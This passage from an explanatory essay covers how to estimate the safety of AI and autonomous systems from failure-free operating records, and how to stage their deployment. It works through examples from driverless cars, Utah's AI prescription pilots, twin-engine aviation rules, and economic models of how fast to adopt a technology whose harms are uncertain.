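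Moving a system to a new place has a similar effect. In Waymo's comparison, the rate of injury crashes among human drivers ranges from 1.95 per million miles in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco, and none of the cities gets much snow. A dispatch system with a good record in one city may struggle in a rural county where callers give directions by farm names.

Trials can also depend on one another. Ten thousand calls during a single heatwave have more in common than ten thousand spread over a year, so they reveal less about the range of emergencies the system will face. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, examine this with conservative Bayesian inference, which combines prior evidence with operating experience by assuming the least favourable beliefs consistent with what is known. In their example,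 an assessor who doubts that the trials are independent gains confidence at first as clean results accumulate, then loses it, and in the long run has none. A sufficiently sceptical assessor begins to see a very long clean run as evidence that conditions have stayed easy throughout.

Salako and Muhammad focus mainly on records that count failures but leave out their type. A safety monitor in a driverless car, for example, can fail by missing a danger or by intervening when there is none. As long as the monitor never fails, the missing detail doesn't change how many correct decisions the assessor needs to see. After one failure, it can change that number greatly. In one of their scenarios, a monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions before its first failure. To regain 95% confidence, an assessor who ignores the types would need roughly 10 billion more correct decisions, while one who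 takes them into account would need about 10 trillion.

Before a monitor fails, a sceptic could reasonably believe that a good monitor never misses a danger. If so, one missed danger proves that this monitor is not a good one, and no amount of later operation without failures restores the sceptic's confidence. The assessor can avoid this problem only with evidence that even good monitors occasionally make both kinds of mistake. If the log doesn't separate the kinds of failure, the problem doesn't arise, but the assessor may end up far too optimistic.

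These are deliberately extreme cases. Salako and Muhammad look for the worst result that any belief consistent with the evidence could produce, and they chose their reliability targets as illustrations, without tying them to crash rates. But acting on their finding takes little work. The dispatch service should record whether each grave error came from ranking a dying caller too low, sending the ambulance to the wrong address or something else. If it has old errors of unrecorded type, it can calculate the result for every possible combination of types and use the least favourable one.

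### Driving tests for machines

A record of failure-free operation takes a long time to build, so testers also try to provoke failures. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, a team led from the University of Michigan (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines two tests that outsiders can run without access to a car's software. One of them, the Behavioral Competency Test, resembles a driving-licence exam. It puts the car in set situations, such as another car cutting in, at several levels of difficulty. It includes ordinary driving because, according to a study the paper cites, over 90% of autonomous-vehicle crashes happen without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand.

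The Driving Intelligence Test puts the car into simulated traffic, where the other drivers do dangerous things far more often than real drivers do. The testers then correct for this. If the simulator makes a dangerous manoeuvre 1,000 times as common as on real roads, each crash that follows counts as a thousandth of a crash. Each simulated trip x gets the weight P(x)/q(x), its probability in normal traffic divided by its probability in the simulator. The weighted average of the crashes estimates the real crash rate from far fewer miles than ordinary driving would take.

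*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) reports the results of trying this on Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving program popular with researchers. The program passed in 6 of 14 situations. It avoided every collision with people on a crosswalk, but it hit people who crossed elsewhere in 79% of cases. In the simulated traffic it crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as human drivers. The tests also revealed that it stopped unexpectedly at certain roundabouts, a fault its developers then fixed.

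Tests like these are better at exposing a bad system than at certifying a good one. A car that crashes every 330 miles would almost certainly crash within a few thousand miles of ordinary driving, so this result doesn't show how precisely the method could measure a car as safe as Waymo's. For such a car, the result would depend on whether the simulated drivers make the same rare mistakes as real ones. Liu and colleagues report that their simulated human traffic produced 2.93 crashes per million miles, against 3.00 in Michigan's records. The match is encouraging, but it is partly a result of tuning the simulator's driver errors to crash statistics. They also tested only in daytime and dry weather, with a 30-mile-an-hour speed limit, and assumed that the car's sensors and other equipment worked.

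The dispatch service could apply this idea at low cost. Before the system answers a real caller, staff could test it on 300 recorded or acted emergency calls, with many more choking infants and callers who cannot speak than on a normal day. If the system mishandles any of these calls, the service finds out without anyone being hurt. If it handles all 300 correctly, the service can claim a failure rate below about 1 in 100 on calls of that kind, but it will still need the 300,000 real calls.

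## Expanding use in stages

At 50 calls a day, the emergency dispatch service would need more than 16 years to collect its 300,000 clean calls. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (Koopman and Wagner, 2020) describes the same circular problem for driverless cars: only wide use can establish how safe a car is, but nobody can justify wide use while its safety is so uncertain.

The usual solution is staged deployment, which means widening a system's use in steps and taking each step only after the previous one has passed a stated test. In Koopman and Wagner's version, called Positive Trust Balance, the developer first tests a self-driving car as far as is practical and follows established engineering standards. The first release then rests on a reasonable expectation of safety, which the developer confirms or corrects with data from the road. They add that this works only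 in a company with a strong safety culture, because a careless company will release a poor first version and promise to fix it later.

To show why testing leaves so much doubt, Koopman and Wagner imagine a developer who uses 100 million miles of recorded driving to build 10 billion miles of simulation. A hazard that turns up on average once in 100 million miles has about a 37% chance of being absent from the recordings, so the simulator may never produce it. They therefore want developers to investigate near misses, which happen more often than crashes and give earlier warning. They don't work out how much larger the second stage can be than the first.

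### Claiming safety for one period at a time

Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014) address that question for aviation in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*. Regulators expect no catastrophic failure in the whole life of an aircraft type, which could be 100 million flights or more, but flight tests before certification might provide only about 1,000. Rushby and colleagues argue that a regulator initially needs enough confidence for perhaps the first six months, when few of the aircraft are in service, rather than for the type's whole life. If those months pass without a failure, that record supports a claim about the next six months with a larger fleet.

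This process is called confidence bootstrapping. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) choose a required chance of getting through the next period without a mishap, such as 95%, and calculate how much further use each mishap-free record can support at that level. They call this the confidence horizon.

### What a clean stage is worth

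Suppose the dispatch system has answered r calls without a grave error. If the service knows nothing else about the system, the chance that it will answer the next n without one is r/(r + n). This formula is the basis for the even odds that Littlewood and Strigini gave in 1993 for an equal amount of further use. For ten times as much use, the chance is only 9%.

Normally the service does know something, because engineers have designed and tested the system with care. Let P0 be the probability, judged before the first call, that the system has no dangerous fault. If it does have one, each call goes gravely wrong with some probability q. The chance of r clean calls is then P0 + (1 − P0)(1 − q)^r, and the chance of r + n clean calls has the same form. Dividing the second by the first gives the chance of n more clean calls after r clean ones:

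[P0 + (1 − P0)(1 − q)^(r+n)] / [P0 + (1 − P0)(1 − q)^r]

Because q is unknown, conservative Bayesian inference uses whichever value of q gives the lowest answer. Rushby and colleagues cite a proof that, given the same P0, no other set of beliefs about the fault leads to a more pessimistic prediction.

Suppose the prior probability that a system has no fault that causes grave errors (P0) is 90%, and the system has handled 10,000 calls without a grave error, with another 10,000 to come. A very rare fault would probably cause no grave error in the next stage either, and a common one would already have caused one. The most dangerous fault lies in between, at about 1 grave error in 14,000 calls. It has a 49% chance of causing none in the first stage, so a clean first stage lowers the probability that the system has this fault from 10% to 5.1%. If the fault is present, it has a 51% chance of causing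 a grave error in the next 10,000 calls. The overall chance of a grave error in that stage is therefore 2.6% (5.1% × 51%), which leaves a 97.4% chance of another clean stage.

The same calculation gives these results for other stages and other starting beliefs:

| Next stage, compared with all clean use so far | No prior knowledge | Worst case, P0 = 50% | Worst case, P0 = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 91% | 97% | 99.6% |
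| Equal | 50% | 83% | 97.4% |
| Three times | 25% | 70% | 95.1% |
| Ten times | 9% | 60% | 92.7% |

These figures agree with those of Bishop and colleagues, who give 94% for a stage five times as large as the past record when P0 is 90%. They loosely treat this as meeting a 95% requirement, but in their table a strict 95% limits the stage to about three times the past record.

The column for no prior knowledge depends on one particular way of representing ignorance. If an assessor is certain that the system has a dangerous fault and assumes the worst case, the formula gives zero no matter how long the clean record is.

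### How fast use can grow

With P0 at 90% and a 95% requirement, each stage can be three times as large as all the use before it. The dispatch service could send the system 50 calls a day for 200 days, then 150 a day for 200 days, then 600 a day for 200 days, and then the full 1,000 a day. If no call went gravely wrong, it would reach 300,000 calls in about two years, instead of the 16 years it would take at 50 a day. A 99% requirement would limit each stage to about 0.3 times past use, so the service would need 14 stages after the first, instead of three, to collect the same number of calls.

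A growing fleet uses up its confidence horizon faster than a fixed one. If a company adds cars at a steady rate, total use grows with the square of time. A record that covers k times its own amount of use in the future therefore covers only √(k + 1) − 1 times its own length in time. For k = 3, each clean year supports one more year. For k = 10, each supports 2.32 more years. A draft by Bishop and colleagues (2021) mistakenly gives this last figure as 3.58.

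Sudden growth shortens the horizon most. In one example with k = 5, a company runs five vehicles at an industrial site for two years and then starts adding ten a month. Its horizon falls to 10 months. If it instead adds three a month for the first year and then moves to ten, the horizon never falls below about 15 months.

Expanding in stages limits the harm from existing faults, though it does not remove them. Fewer callers encounter a fault before somebody corrects it, and the human dispatchers are still on staff. The service should therefore tie staff cuts to the stages. If it lets the dispatchers go during the first stage because it expects to pass the others, it loses most of the protection the stages were meant to provide.

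### Where the starting confidence comes from

When P0 is 90%, the worst case never drops below 90%, even if the next stage is a thousand times as large as the last. Most of the reassurance in the right-hand column therefore comes from P0, a judgement made before the first call. Bishop and colleagues acknowledge this for very large expansions.

Such judgements have been badly wrong. Bishop and colleagues mention early Space Shuttle software that had a 1 in 67 chance of failing to start properly on each flight, and the first Ariane 5 control system, which was certain to destroy the rocket. Both were expensive projects with extensive checking. Littlewood and Strigini suggest testing a developer's claim against the developer's track record. If n earlier products from the same process all succeeded, and there is no other evidence, the expected chance that the next one succeeds is (n + 1)/(n +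 2). To justify a P0 of 90% this way, a developer would need eight comparable products in a row without a dangerous fault, and few makers of AI systems have that many.

Following good practice is not an easy substitute. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, complained that engineers still hadn't agreed how much reliability to infer when a system's makers followed IEC 61508, a widely used safety standard. Rushby and colleagues proposed asking aircraft certifiers how many of 100 approved programs they would expect ever to fail from a given kind of flaw, and counting how many programs in service had never failed. Both methods would at least replace a guess with an estimate that others could challenge.

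It is hard to believe that a system that learns from data has no dangerous faults. Bishop and colleagues concede this for cars on public roads, so they let P0 stand for the probability that failures are too rare to matter during the next stage. In their example, a company is 80% confident that its car has no more than one accident in 100 million kilometres, and it wants a 90% chance of a test period without accidents. It runs one car for a month, then three, then nine. The approximation holds for about the first million kilometres, after which the company needs better evidence about the car.

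The dispatch service cannot go even that far if it is only 90% confident that its system meets the limit of 1 grave error in 100,000 calls. After 10,000 calls without a grave error, the worst-case chance of handling another 10,000 without one is then 88%, compared with 97.4% under the simpler formula. A system exactly at the limit has a 10% chance of making a grave error in its first 10,000 calls and a 50% chance of making one by about 70,000.

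After one grave error, the method provides no assurance about the next stage. Bishop and colleagues think this is the right response early on, when a failure suggests that the system is much worse than anyone believed. Later it is too harsh, because even an acceptable system will eventually fail. The service should decide before it starts how many errors would require it to go back a stage, and once it has enough calls, it should measure the error rate directly.

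### Utah's AI prescriptions

Utah tests AI in medicine by temporarily suspending some of its licensing rules and reducing doctors' checks as the number of patients grows. On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began offering an app that examines photographs of a patient's face, chooses from eight acne creams and gels, and sends a prescription to a pharmacy. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reports that doctors approve the first 100 patients' prescriptions before they are sent and review the next 400 patients' prescriptions afterwards. Two earlier pilots, by Doctronic and Legion Health, renew prescriptions that a clinician has already written.

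| Pilot | Doctors check before issue | Doctors check every case after issue | Later checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nolla, acne creams and gels | First 100 patients | Next 400 patients | At least 10%, monthly |
| Doctronic, common medicines | First 250 patients | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10%, monthly |
| Legion, psychiatric medicines | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | Random samples, monthly |

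Accounts of Nolla's last stage differ. KDXU's *Utah First to Launch Acne A.I. Prescriptions* describes weekly samples instead of monthly ones.

Only some of these stages have a pass mark. For Legion, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires the AI and doctors to agree on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lists agreement with doctors among the things Doctronic must measure but sets no level for moving to the next stage. Nolla must also report its agreement rate and tell the state about any adverse event within 24 hours, according to Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah*.

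A numerical pass mark can still let a poor system through. Legion's system passes the first stage if it disagrees with doctors on no more than four of the first 250 requests. A system that would agree with doctors only 97% of the time in the long run has about a one in eight chance of passing. The second stage is a stronger test because it is four times as long.

Agreement is also an imperfect measure of safety. A doctor may be wrong, or may approve the AI's choice without much thought, and many disagreements are harmless. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* says that Doctronic classified its reported disagreements as no risk, minor risk or minor-to-moderate risk. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* cautions that the first five months of results come from a small sample and from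 Doctronic's own doctors, though the state has begun an independent review. For Nolla, a doctor chosen by the state licensing board oversees the reviews.

### Twin-engine airliners and driverless cars

Airlines have operated under staged permissions of this kind for four decades. From 1953, American rules generally kept twin-engine airliners within 60 minutes of an airport, measured at their one-engine speed. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began to allow 120 minutes in 1985 and 180 in 1988. These permissions, known as ETOPS, let twin-engine airliners fly direct routes across the oceans.

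The permitted time depends on how often engines of that type shut down in flight. For 120 minutes, the FAA's limit is about 0.05 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours across the world fleet. The limit is 0.02 for 180 minutes and 0.01 for longer times. If one engine has stopped and the other fails independently at the permitted rate, the chance that the second engine also fails during a two-hour flight to safety is 1 in 10,000. Over three hours at the stricter rate, the chance is about 1 in 17,000, so the stricter limit more than makes up for the extra hour.

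Regulators can check these limits because single-engine shutdowns are fairly common, while the loss of both engines is too rare to measure. A hundred twin-engine aircraft that each fly 4,000 hours a year log 800,000 engine-hours, so they would have 16 shutdowns a year at the 180-minute limit. Koopman and Wagner advise studying near misses for the same reason. This method works only if the common event is a good guide to the rare one, and it may not be, because bad fuel or a maintenance mistake can stop both engines together. The rules therefore limit when the same mechanic can work on both engines during one visit, and they require an airline to look for a common cause if its shutdown rate rises too far.

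Under the early rules, an airline normally flew for a year at 120 minutes before it could apply for 180. In 1995 the Boeing 777 received permission for 180 minutes when it entered service, after an unusually demanding programme of engine and flight tests. This suggests that a developer can skip a stage if it has other strong evidence, though Boeing and its engine makers also had decades of experience with similar machines.

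In California, a driverless-car company needs separate permits from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to test with a safety driver, to test without one, and to deploy the cars for public use. To carry paying passengers, it also needs permits from the state's Public Utilities Commission. Each step removes a protection or exposes more people. Regulators can also reverse these steps. In October 2023, the DMV suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, about eleven weeks after the commission allowed it to charge for driverless rides across San Francisco at any hour.

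For years the DMV relied mainly on each company's own certification that its tests showed the cars to be safe, without setting a maximum crash rate. In April 2025 the department proposed a minimum distance for each testing stage of 50,000 miles for cars and 500,000 for heavy trucks. This would stop companies from rushing through a stage, but 50,000 miles provides very little evidence of safety. Human drivers would average 0.2 crashes over that distance, at the rate of 4.06 crashes per million miles that IIHS researchers used. A car that crashed five times as often would still have about a 37% chance of finishing without a crash.

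### How stages fail

A service can easily move to the next stage on the scheduled date without having collected the planned evidence. A manager may plan a 200-day pilot to collect 10,000 calls, find that staff sent the system only 10 a day, and move on anyway because the budget requires it. The service then has only 2,000 clean calls, and a second stage of 30,000 calls is 15 times as large as its record. If P0 is 50%, the shortfall lowers the worst-case chance of a clean second stage from 70% to 57%. If P0 is 90%, the chance falls only from 95% to 92%, so a team that is already confident will hardly notice the missing evidence.

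Utah measures its stages in patients instead of days, which is better, but its agreements have end dates. Doctronic has a 12-month agreement and was still in its first stage after five months. If that was because it hadn't reached 250 patients, it was taking on fewer than 50 a month, and the next 1,000 would take more than 20 months at that pace. The state may have to decide whether to renew the agreement before the second stage has produced much evidence.

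Early users are often easier to serve than later ones. Nolla's pilot accepts only adults with mild to moderate acne and excludes people who are pregnant or have weakened immune systems. These exclusions protect patients, but they also make a good record weaker evidence about the people left out. In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, Nolla's chief medical adviser expresses hope of treating patients from the age of 13, and the company is exploring birth control. For driverless cars, Koopman and Wagner warn about companies that collect "easy" miles. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) models driving at junctions separately from driving between them because a car's safety can differ between the two.

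A system that does well on easy cases can still make too many errors once it takes on a small share of hard ones. Suppose the dispatch pilot takes only straightforward calls, on which the system makes 1 grave error in a million. It then has a 74% chance of handling 300,000 calls without a grave error. But suppose 5% of all calls are hard, perhaps because the caller is a child or can't speak freely, and the system makes a grave error in 1 of every 5,000 of those. Once it answers all calls, its overall rate is about 1 in 91,000, which exceeds the service's limit. The service could avoid this by including hard calls from the start, with a dispatcher listening to each one.

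An update that could have introduced a new fault also resets the record, returning r to zero. The worst-case chance of a clean next stage then falls to P0, or 90% in the main example. Bishop and colleagues would let a developer keep the old record if it can show convincingly that the new version is at least as safe. Otherwise, the new version should start on a small share of calls while the old one handles the rest.

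Littlewood and Strigini point out that an update meant to fix a known fault may introduce a new one of any severity, and that only a long run without failure can rule this out. Even successful repairs bring diminishing gains, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first. In tests of one command-and-control program, the average time between failures rose less than fourfold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while total testing time rose almost twelvefold.

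A stage may also be too small to reveal rare harm. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. If Nolla's app seriously harmed 1 patient in 200, there would still be an 8% chance that none of its first 500 patients was seriously harmed. After those 500, doctors may review as few as a tenth of the prescriptions. If the app wrote 10,000 prescriptions a month and 1 in 1,000 was wrong, a 10% sample would contain, on average, one of the ten mistakes.

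For acne creams this may be acceptable, because the likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, and a patient can stop using the cream. The same ladder would be much too short for a drug that could kill one patient in a thousand. When a stage is too small to detect the harm that matters, moving to the next one means accepting an unmeasured risk. Littlewood and Strigini suggested in 2011 that society might accept a less strict requirement early in a system's life, but they wanted people to make that choice openly, as a political judgement about acceptable risk, and not present it as a technical conclusion.

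## Choosing how fast to go when harms are uncertain

A trial can miss harms that are rare, build up slowly, or take a form nobody thought to look for. To learn about them, a government or company can wait while researchers study the system and evidence comes in from elsewhere, but this postpones the system's benefits. It can instead start using the system and watch for trouble, but this exposes people to the harm. The right speed therefore depends largely on whether waiting or use would reveal the harms.

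### A worked example

Suppose a country's hospitals could let an AI system set patients' doses of common medicines. There is a 10% chance that the system is dangerous in a way that testing has missed. If it is safe, it will bring benefits worth £10 million a year for the next ten years, until something better replaces it. If it is dangerous, using it everywhere will do £500 million of irreversible harm in the first year. Using it for fewer patients reduces the benefit and the harm in proportion.

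Deploying the system everywhere now is worth £40 million on average (0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500). But suppose a year of research would reveal any danger. If the hospitals wait for the result, they will deploy the system only if it is safe, and they will still get nine years of benefits. Waiting is therefore worth £81 million on average (0.9 × 90). The hospitals give up £9 million of expected benefits to avoid £50 million of expected harm.

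Research may reveal nothing, though, perhaps because the harm comes from how busy doctors respond to the system. In that case, hospitals that wait a year and then deploy it lose a year's benefits without learning anything, and the expected value is £31 million (0.9 × 90 − 0.1 × 500). If they instead use the system for 5% of patients during that year, and this pilot is certain to expose any danger, the expected value is about £79 million (0.9 × 90.5 − 0.1 × 25).

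| Choice | Value if a year's research reveals the danger | Value if only use reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy everywhere now | £40 million | £40 million |
| Wait a year | £81 million | £31 million |
| Pilot on 5% of patients for a year | £79 million | £79 million |

Hospitals that don't know whether research alone would reveal the danger should choose the pilot. Compared with waiting, it costs them £2 million if research would have been enough and gains them £48 million if not. This advice assumes that such a small pilot would expose the danger, which is often doubtful.

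### The case for starting slowly

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) study the case where people learn about the danger as time passes. They imagine an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may be dangerous. If it is, a disaster will eventually reveal this, and some of the sectors that have switched will be unable to go back. Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that the damage is greater when the technology is more capable, and that the number of sectors that have switched doesn't affect when the disaster happens.

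Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that the technology is safe. In the paper's illustration, the technology initially has a 20% probability of being dangerous, and if it is dangerous, it causes a disaster after 20 years on average. Twenty years without a disaster would lower the probability that it is dangerous to about 8%, and forty years would lower it to about 3%.

A sector should switch once the extra output it would gain exceeds the expected loss from a disaster, which is μ × λ × η × D. Here μ is the current probability that the technology is dangerous, λ is the yearly rate at which a dangerous technology causes its disaster, η is the probability that the sector can't go back, and D is everything the sector would lose, at the time of the disaster and afterward, if it couldn't go back.

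Adoption should be gradual because the sectors with the least to lose pass this test first. It should also typically start slowly and then speed up, following a convex path. Once μ is small, it falls by a roughly constant percentage each year, and each time it halves, the economy can tolerate about twice as much damage in the next sector to switch.

Acemoglu and Lensman set the old technology's growth at 2% a year and discount future output by 4% a year. Damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output, and half the sectors that have switched can't go back. Full adoption should then take about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8%. Their formula also gives the years in between:

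| Growth of the new technology | First sector switches | Half have switched | All have switched | All have switched, if firms decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6% a year | Year 18 | Year 35 | Year 43 | Year 31 |
| 3.8% a year | Year 9 | Year 48 | Year 59 | Year 40 |

Part of this delay would occur even without any danger, because the two technologies start out equally good and nobody gains by switching at first.

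The faster-growing technology starts spreading earlier because it soon outperforms the old one, but it should take longer to spread everywhere. This is because its potential damage also grows faster, and because a short delay matters less when most of the benefits lie far in the future. At a 4% discount rate, output that grows by 2.6% a year is worth about 71 times its first year's value, and output that grows by 3.8% is worth 500 times. A year's delay loses roughly one year's output in both cases, but the loss from being stuck with a harmful technology is about seven times as large in the faster one.

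This result depends on growth being close to the discount rate. At a discount rate of 6%, every sector switches by year 24 for the faster technology and year 31 for the slower one under the same formula. Acemoglu and Lensman also find that adoption should be faster when growth is faster in sectors where the damage would be smaller than the output. A gradual start is still best in those sectors, so the case for starting slowly is stronger than the case for slowing down when progress is fast.

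Firms go too fast in this model because they bear only part of the damage. In the example in the table's last column, the sector would suffer damage of four times its output, but the firm counts only half of that. Similarly, if the hospital system's supplier received all the benefits but expected to pay for less than £90 million of the £500 million harm, it would do better to deploy at once, even if a year's research were certain to reveal the danger.

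Firms may also adopt the technology in the wrong order, since some of the most harmful uses can be profitable. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI-generated disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media companies. A government could correct this by setting a different tax for each sector, equal to the expected damage that its firms ignore, but it would need to know a great deal about every sector. A simpler policy is to keep the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until a set date and let the others decide for themselves whether to use it.

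### What delay costs

Delay also harms people, although nobody can identify them. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes a model by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves that compares possible futures for American roads. In one, driverless cars go on sale in 2020, when they are 10% safer than the average human driver. They are about 90% safer by 2035 and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In another, regulators keep the cars off the market until 2040, when they are nearly perfect, and the cars save 580,000 lives by 2070. Early introduction saved more lives in the long run in all 500 scenarios that Kalra and Groves examined, and in the near term in most of them.

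The early cars do better because people use them for 20 more years and because driving helps developers improve them. But these scenarios assume that the early cars are safer than human drivers from the start, which test-driving alone could not prove before release. They therefore leave out the main worry in the hospital example, that the new system may be worse than the old one without anyone knowing. Kalra thought the right moment for release was probably somewhere between "just better than average" and nearly perfect, because of the risk of a public backlash. RAND discloses that Kalra's spouse co-founded a company developing autonomous vehicles, and says that neither he nor the companies he worked for influenced the report.

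The argument against waiting is strongest when the danger is unlikely or waiting would reveal little. In the hospital example, each year of delay costs £9 million in expected benefits. If research would eventually reveal the danger, the hospitals could wait five years, but not six, for the result and still do better than by deploying at once. If the probability of danger were below about 2%, even a one-year wait would cost more than it saved.

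In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) applies similar reasoning to AI far more capable than people, comparing its development to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He concludes that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting, but his calculation considers only people already alive. Counting future generations as well makes a catastrophe much worse and gives less reason to hurry. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) identifies another drawback of waiting, which is that the models AI developers have already built remain a hazard during a pause.

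### When using the system is the better way to learn

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, questions the assumption that dangers become known simply as time passes. Gans calls this "lab learning" and thinks it suits products such as medicines, which behave much the same in a trial as in ordinary use. It works less well when people change their behaviour in response to the technology. For example, students who can get an essay from a chatbot may lose motivation at first but later find that it gives them better ways to learn, which a short study would miss.

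In Gans's model, a planner chooses how widely to use AI in each of two periods. If AI is harmful, the chance of finding out in the first period equals the share of possible use the planner allows, so 5% use has a 5% chance of revealing the harm and full use is certain to reveal it. When the planner can reverse the decision, the best choice is to use AI everywhere or not at all.

Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 in each period and has a 30% probability of also doing harm of 5. If the planner can't learn from using AI, it should reject it, because the average result is a loss of 0.5 per period (1 − 0.3 × 5). But full use in the first period shows whether AI is harmful. There is a 70% probability that it is not, in which case the planner gains 1 in the second period. If the planner values that later gain at 90%, the total is 0.13 (−0.5 + 0.9 × 0.7), so trying AI everywhere is worth the initial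 loss. With these figures, the planner should accept a probability of harm of up to 32%, compared with 20% if there were nothing to learn. The general formula in the January 2024 draft has a sign error that would put the limit at 46%.

The planner has more reason for caution when adoption can't be reversed. A planner who would otherwise have used AI everywhere should hold back a little in case bad news arrives. One who would otherwise have refused it may want to try it on a small scale, because good news could justify wider use later. The paper appeared in *Economic Policy* in 2025 with the same main conclusion, that learning through use generally favours faster adoption, especially if adoption is reversible.

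The hospital example changes in the same way. Suppose the £500 million of harm builds up evenly over ten years, and the hospitals can stop it by withdrawing the system. If a year of full use reveals the danger, the harm by then will be only £50 million. Deploying everywhere now is then worth £85 million (0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 50), more than they could get by waiting for research.

Whether the hospitals can withdraw the system is partly up to them, because they need to keep enough pharmacists who can set doses without it. The case for deploying quickly therefore weakens as they come to depend on the system.

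### How large a pilot needs to be

In *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, an article for a general audience, Gans (2024) recommends small-scale experiments instead of a pause. His economic model suggests why small experiments can disappoint. In the original hospital example, a pilot on 5% of patients with only a 5% chance of revealing the danger is worth about £31 million, hardly more than waiting and learning nothing. In general, the pilot is worth £29 million plus £50 million times its chance of revealing the danger, and it is better than deploying everywhere at once only if that chance exceeds 22%.

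Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, assume that the first few users reveal more than later ones. They set the chance of learning something useful at (m/κ)^α, where m is the number of people in the test, κ is the number that would guarantee an answer, and α is between 0 and 1. If α is 0.5 and only a test on every patient would guarantee an answer, a 5% pilot has a 22% chance of revealing the danger, so the hospitals do about as well as they would with full deployment. The best pilot would cover about 37% of patients and be worth £46 million.

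The figure of 0.5 is arbitrary, but for errors that affect people one at a time, the number of cases gives a better estimate. A year's pilot on 5% of the emergency dispatch service's calls would cover about 18,000 of them. It would have an 84% chance of exposing a fault that causes a grave error once in 10,000 calls, but only a 17% chance of exposing one that does so once in 100,000. Harms that arise only when everyone uses a system, such as many hospitals running short of the same medicine at once, may not appear in a small pilot.

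Guerreiro and colleagues recommend a two-stage rule. A regulator first decides whether a system can go straight to general release or needs a limited test, then uses the test results to approve or withdraw it. They prefer this to taxing harm because developers may sincerely believe that their products are safe, and a regulator that can't observe those beliefs can't set the right tax. They cite Anthropic's Project Glasswing, a restricted release of its Claude Mythos model announced in April 2026, as an example of a company limiting a release to learn about the model's risks.

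### A cap that changes with the evidence

A regulator may not know how a firm learns about its own product or what the firm has privately found. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) look for a rule that works without that knowledge. In their model, a firm chooses how far to develop or deploy a technology in each period and can never scale back. The technology is either good, so society gains from having more of it, or bad, so society loses. Evidence can come from scaling up, from the passage of time or from both together, as when a side effect appears only after many people have used a product for several years. The firm knows at least as much as the regulator. It is more willing to take risks than the regulator because it bears too little of the harm or keeps too much of the gain.

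Koh and Sanguanmoo propose an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the firm may scale up the technology in each period, which the regulator revises as evidence arrives. The regulator sets the cap by working out what it would do in the firm's place, using only the information the regulator has. The firm can do as it likes up to the cap and pays no tax. For the hospital system, the cap might be 5% of patients in the first year and 100% in the second if no danger has appeared. If danger has appeared, the cap would stay at 5%, because in the model the firm can't scale back.

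Their first theorem is that no other rule, including any tax or subsidy, guarantees society a better average result in the worst case, across all the ways the firm might learn and all the attitudes to risk that the model allows. The firm may know nothing that the regulator doesn't, in which case no rule can do better than the regulator's own plan. The cap always does at least as well as that plan, because a firm that goes as fast as the cap allows is following it. If the firm goes slower, it has a reason to worry, and anything that worries a risk-loving firm enough to slow it down would worry society even more.

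The second theorem is about whether the regulator will keep the rule it announced. A regulator that learns something new may want to drop its rule, and a firm that expects the rules to change may stall in the hope of better terms. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, among the rules with the best guarantee, the adaptive speed limit is the only one the regulator would never have reason to replace partway through. The proof applies when the technology can take only a finite number of levels.

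The cap mainly protects society from a firm that grows confident too easily. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024), an earlier paper that considers only learning through use, shows that the worst case without such a limit is "weak optimism". Each step without a disaster reassures the firm just enough to continue, although society would want to stop if it had the same evidence. This can easily happen when harms are rare and extreme, because a dangerous technology then looks safe until the disaster.

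These results support a type of rule, but a regulator can't use them to choose between a 5% cap and a 50% cap. They also depend on the technology being irreversible. If hospitals can switch a system off and return to their old methods the same day, the theorems don't apply, and Gans's argument for speed may be more relevant.

The assumption that a technology is either good or bad is just as restrictive. It excludes technologies that become harmful only when widely used, such as a trading program that may be harmless at one bank but dangerous if every bank adopts it. The model also excludes firms that profit from the harm itself, like the social media companies in Acemoglu and Lensman's example. Such a firm might hold back a good technology and deploy a bad one as widely as possible, so its caution would no longer be a useful signal.

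Koh and Sanguanmoo allow for the possibility that a bad technology becomes good while society waits, for instance because researchers find a fix or lawmakers pass a law that prevents the harm. They say both theorems still hold if the regulator accounts for this in its plan. They leave open who should set the limits and how anyone would monitor and enforce them.

### Why a firm may choose to wait

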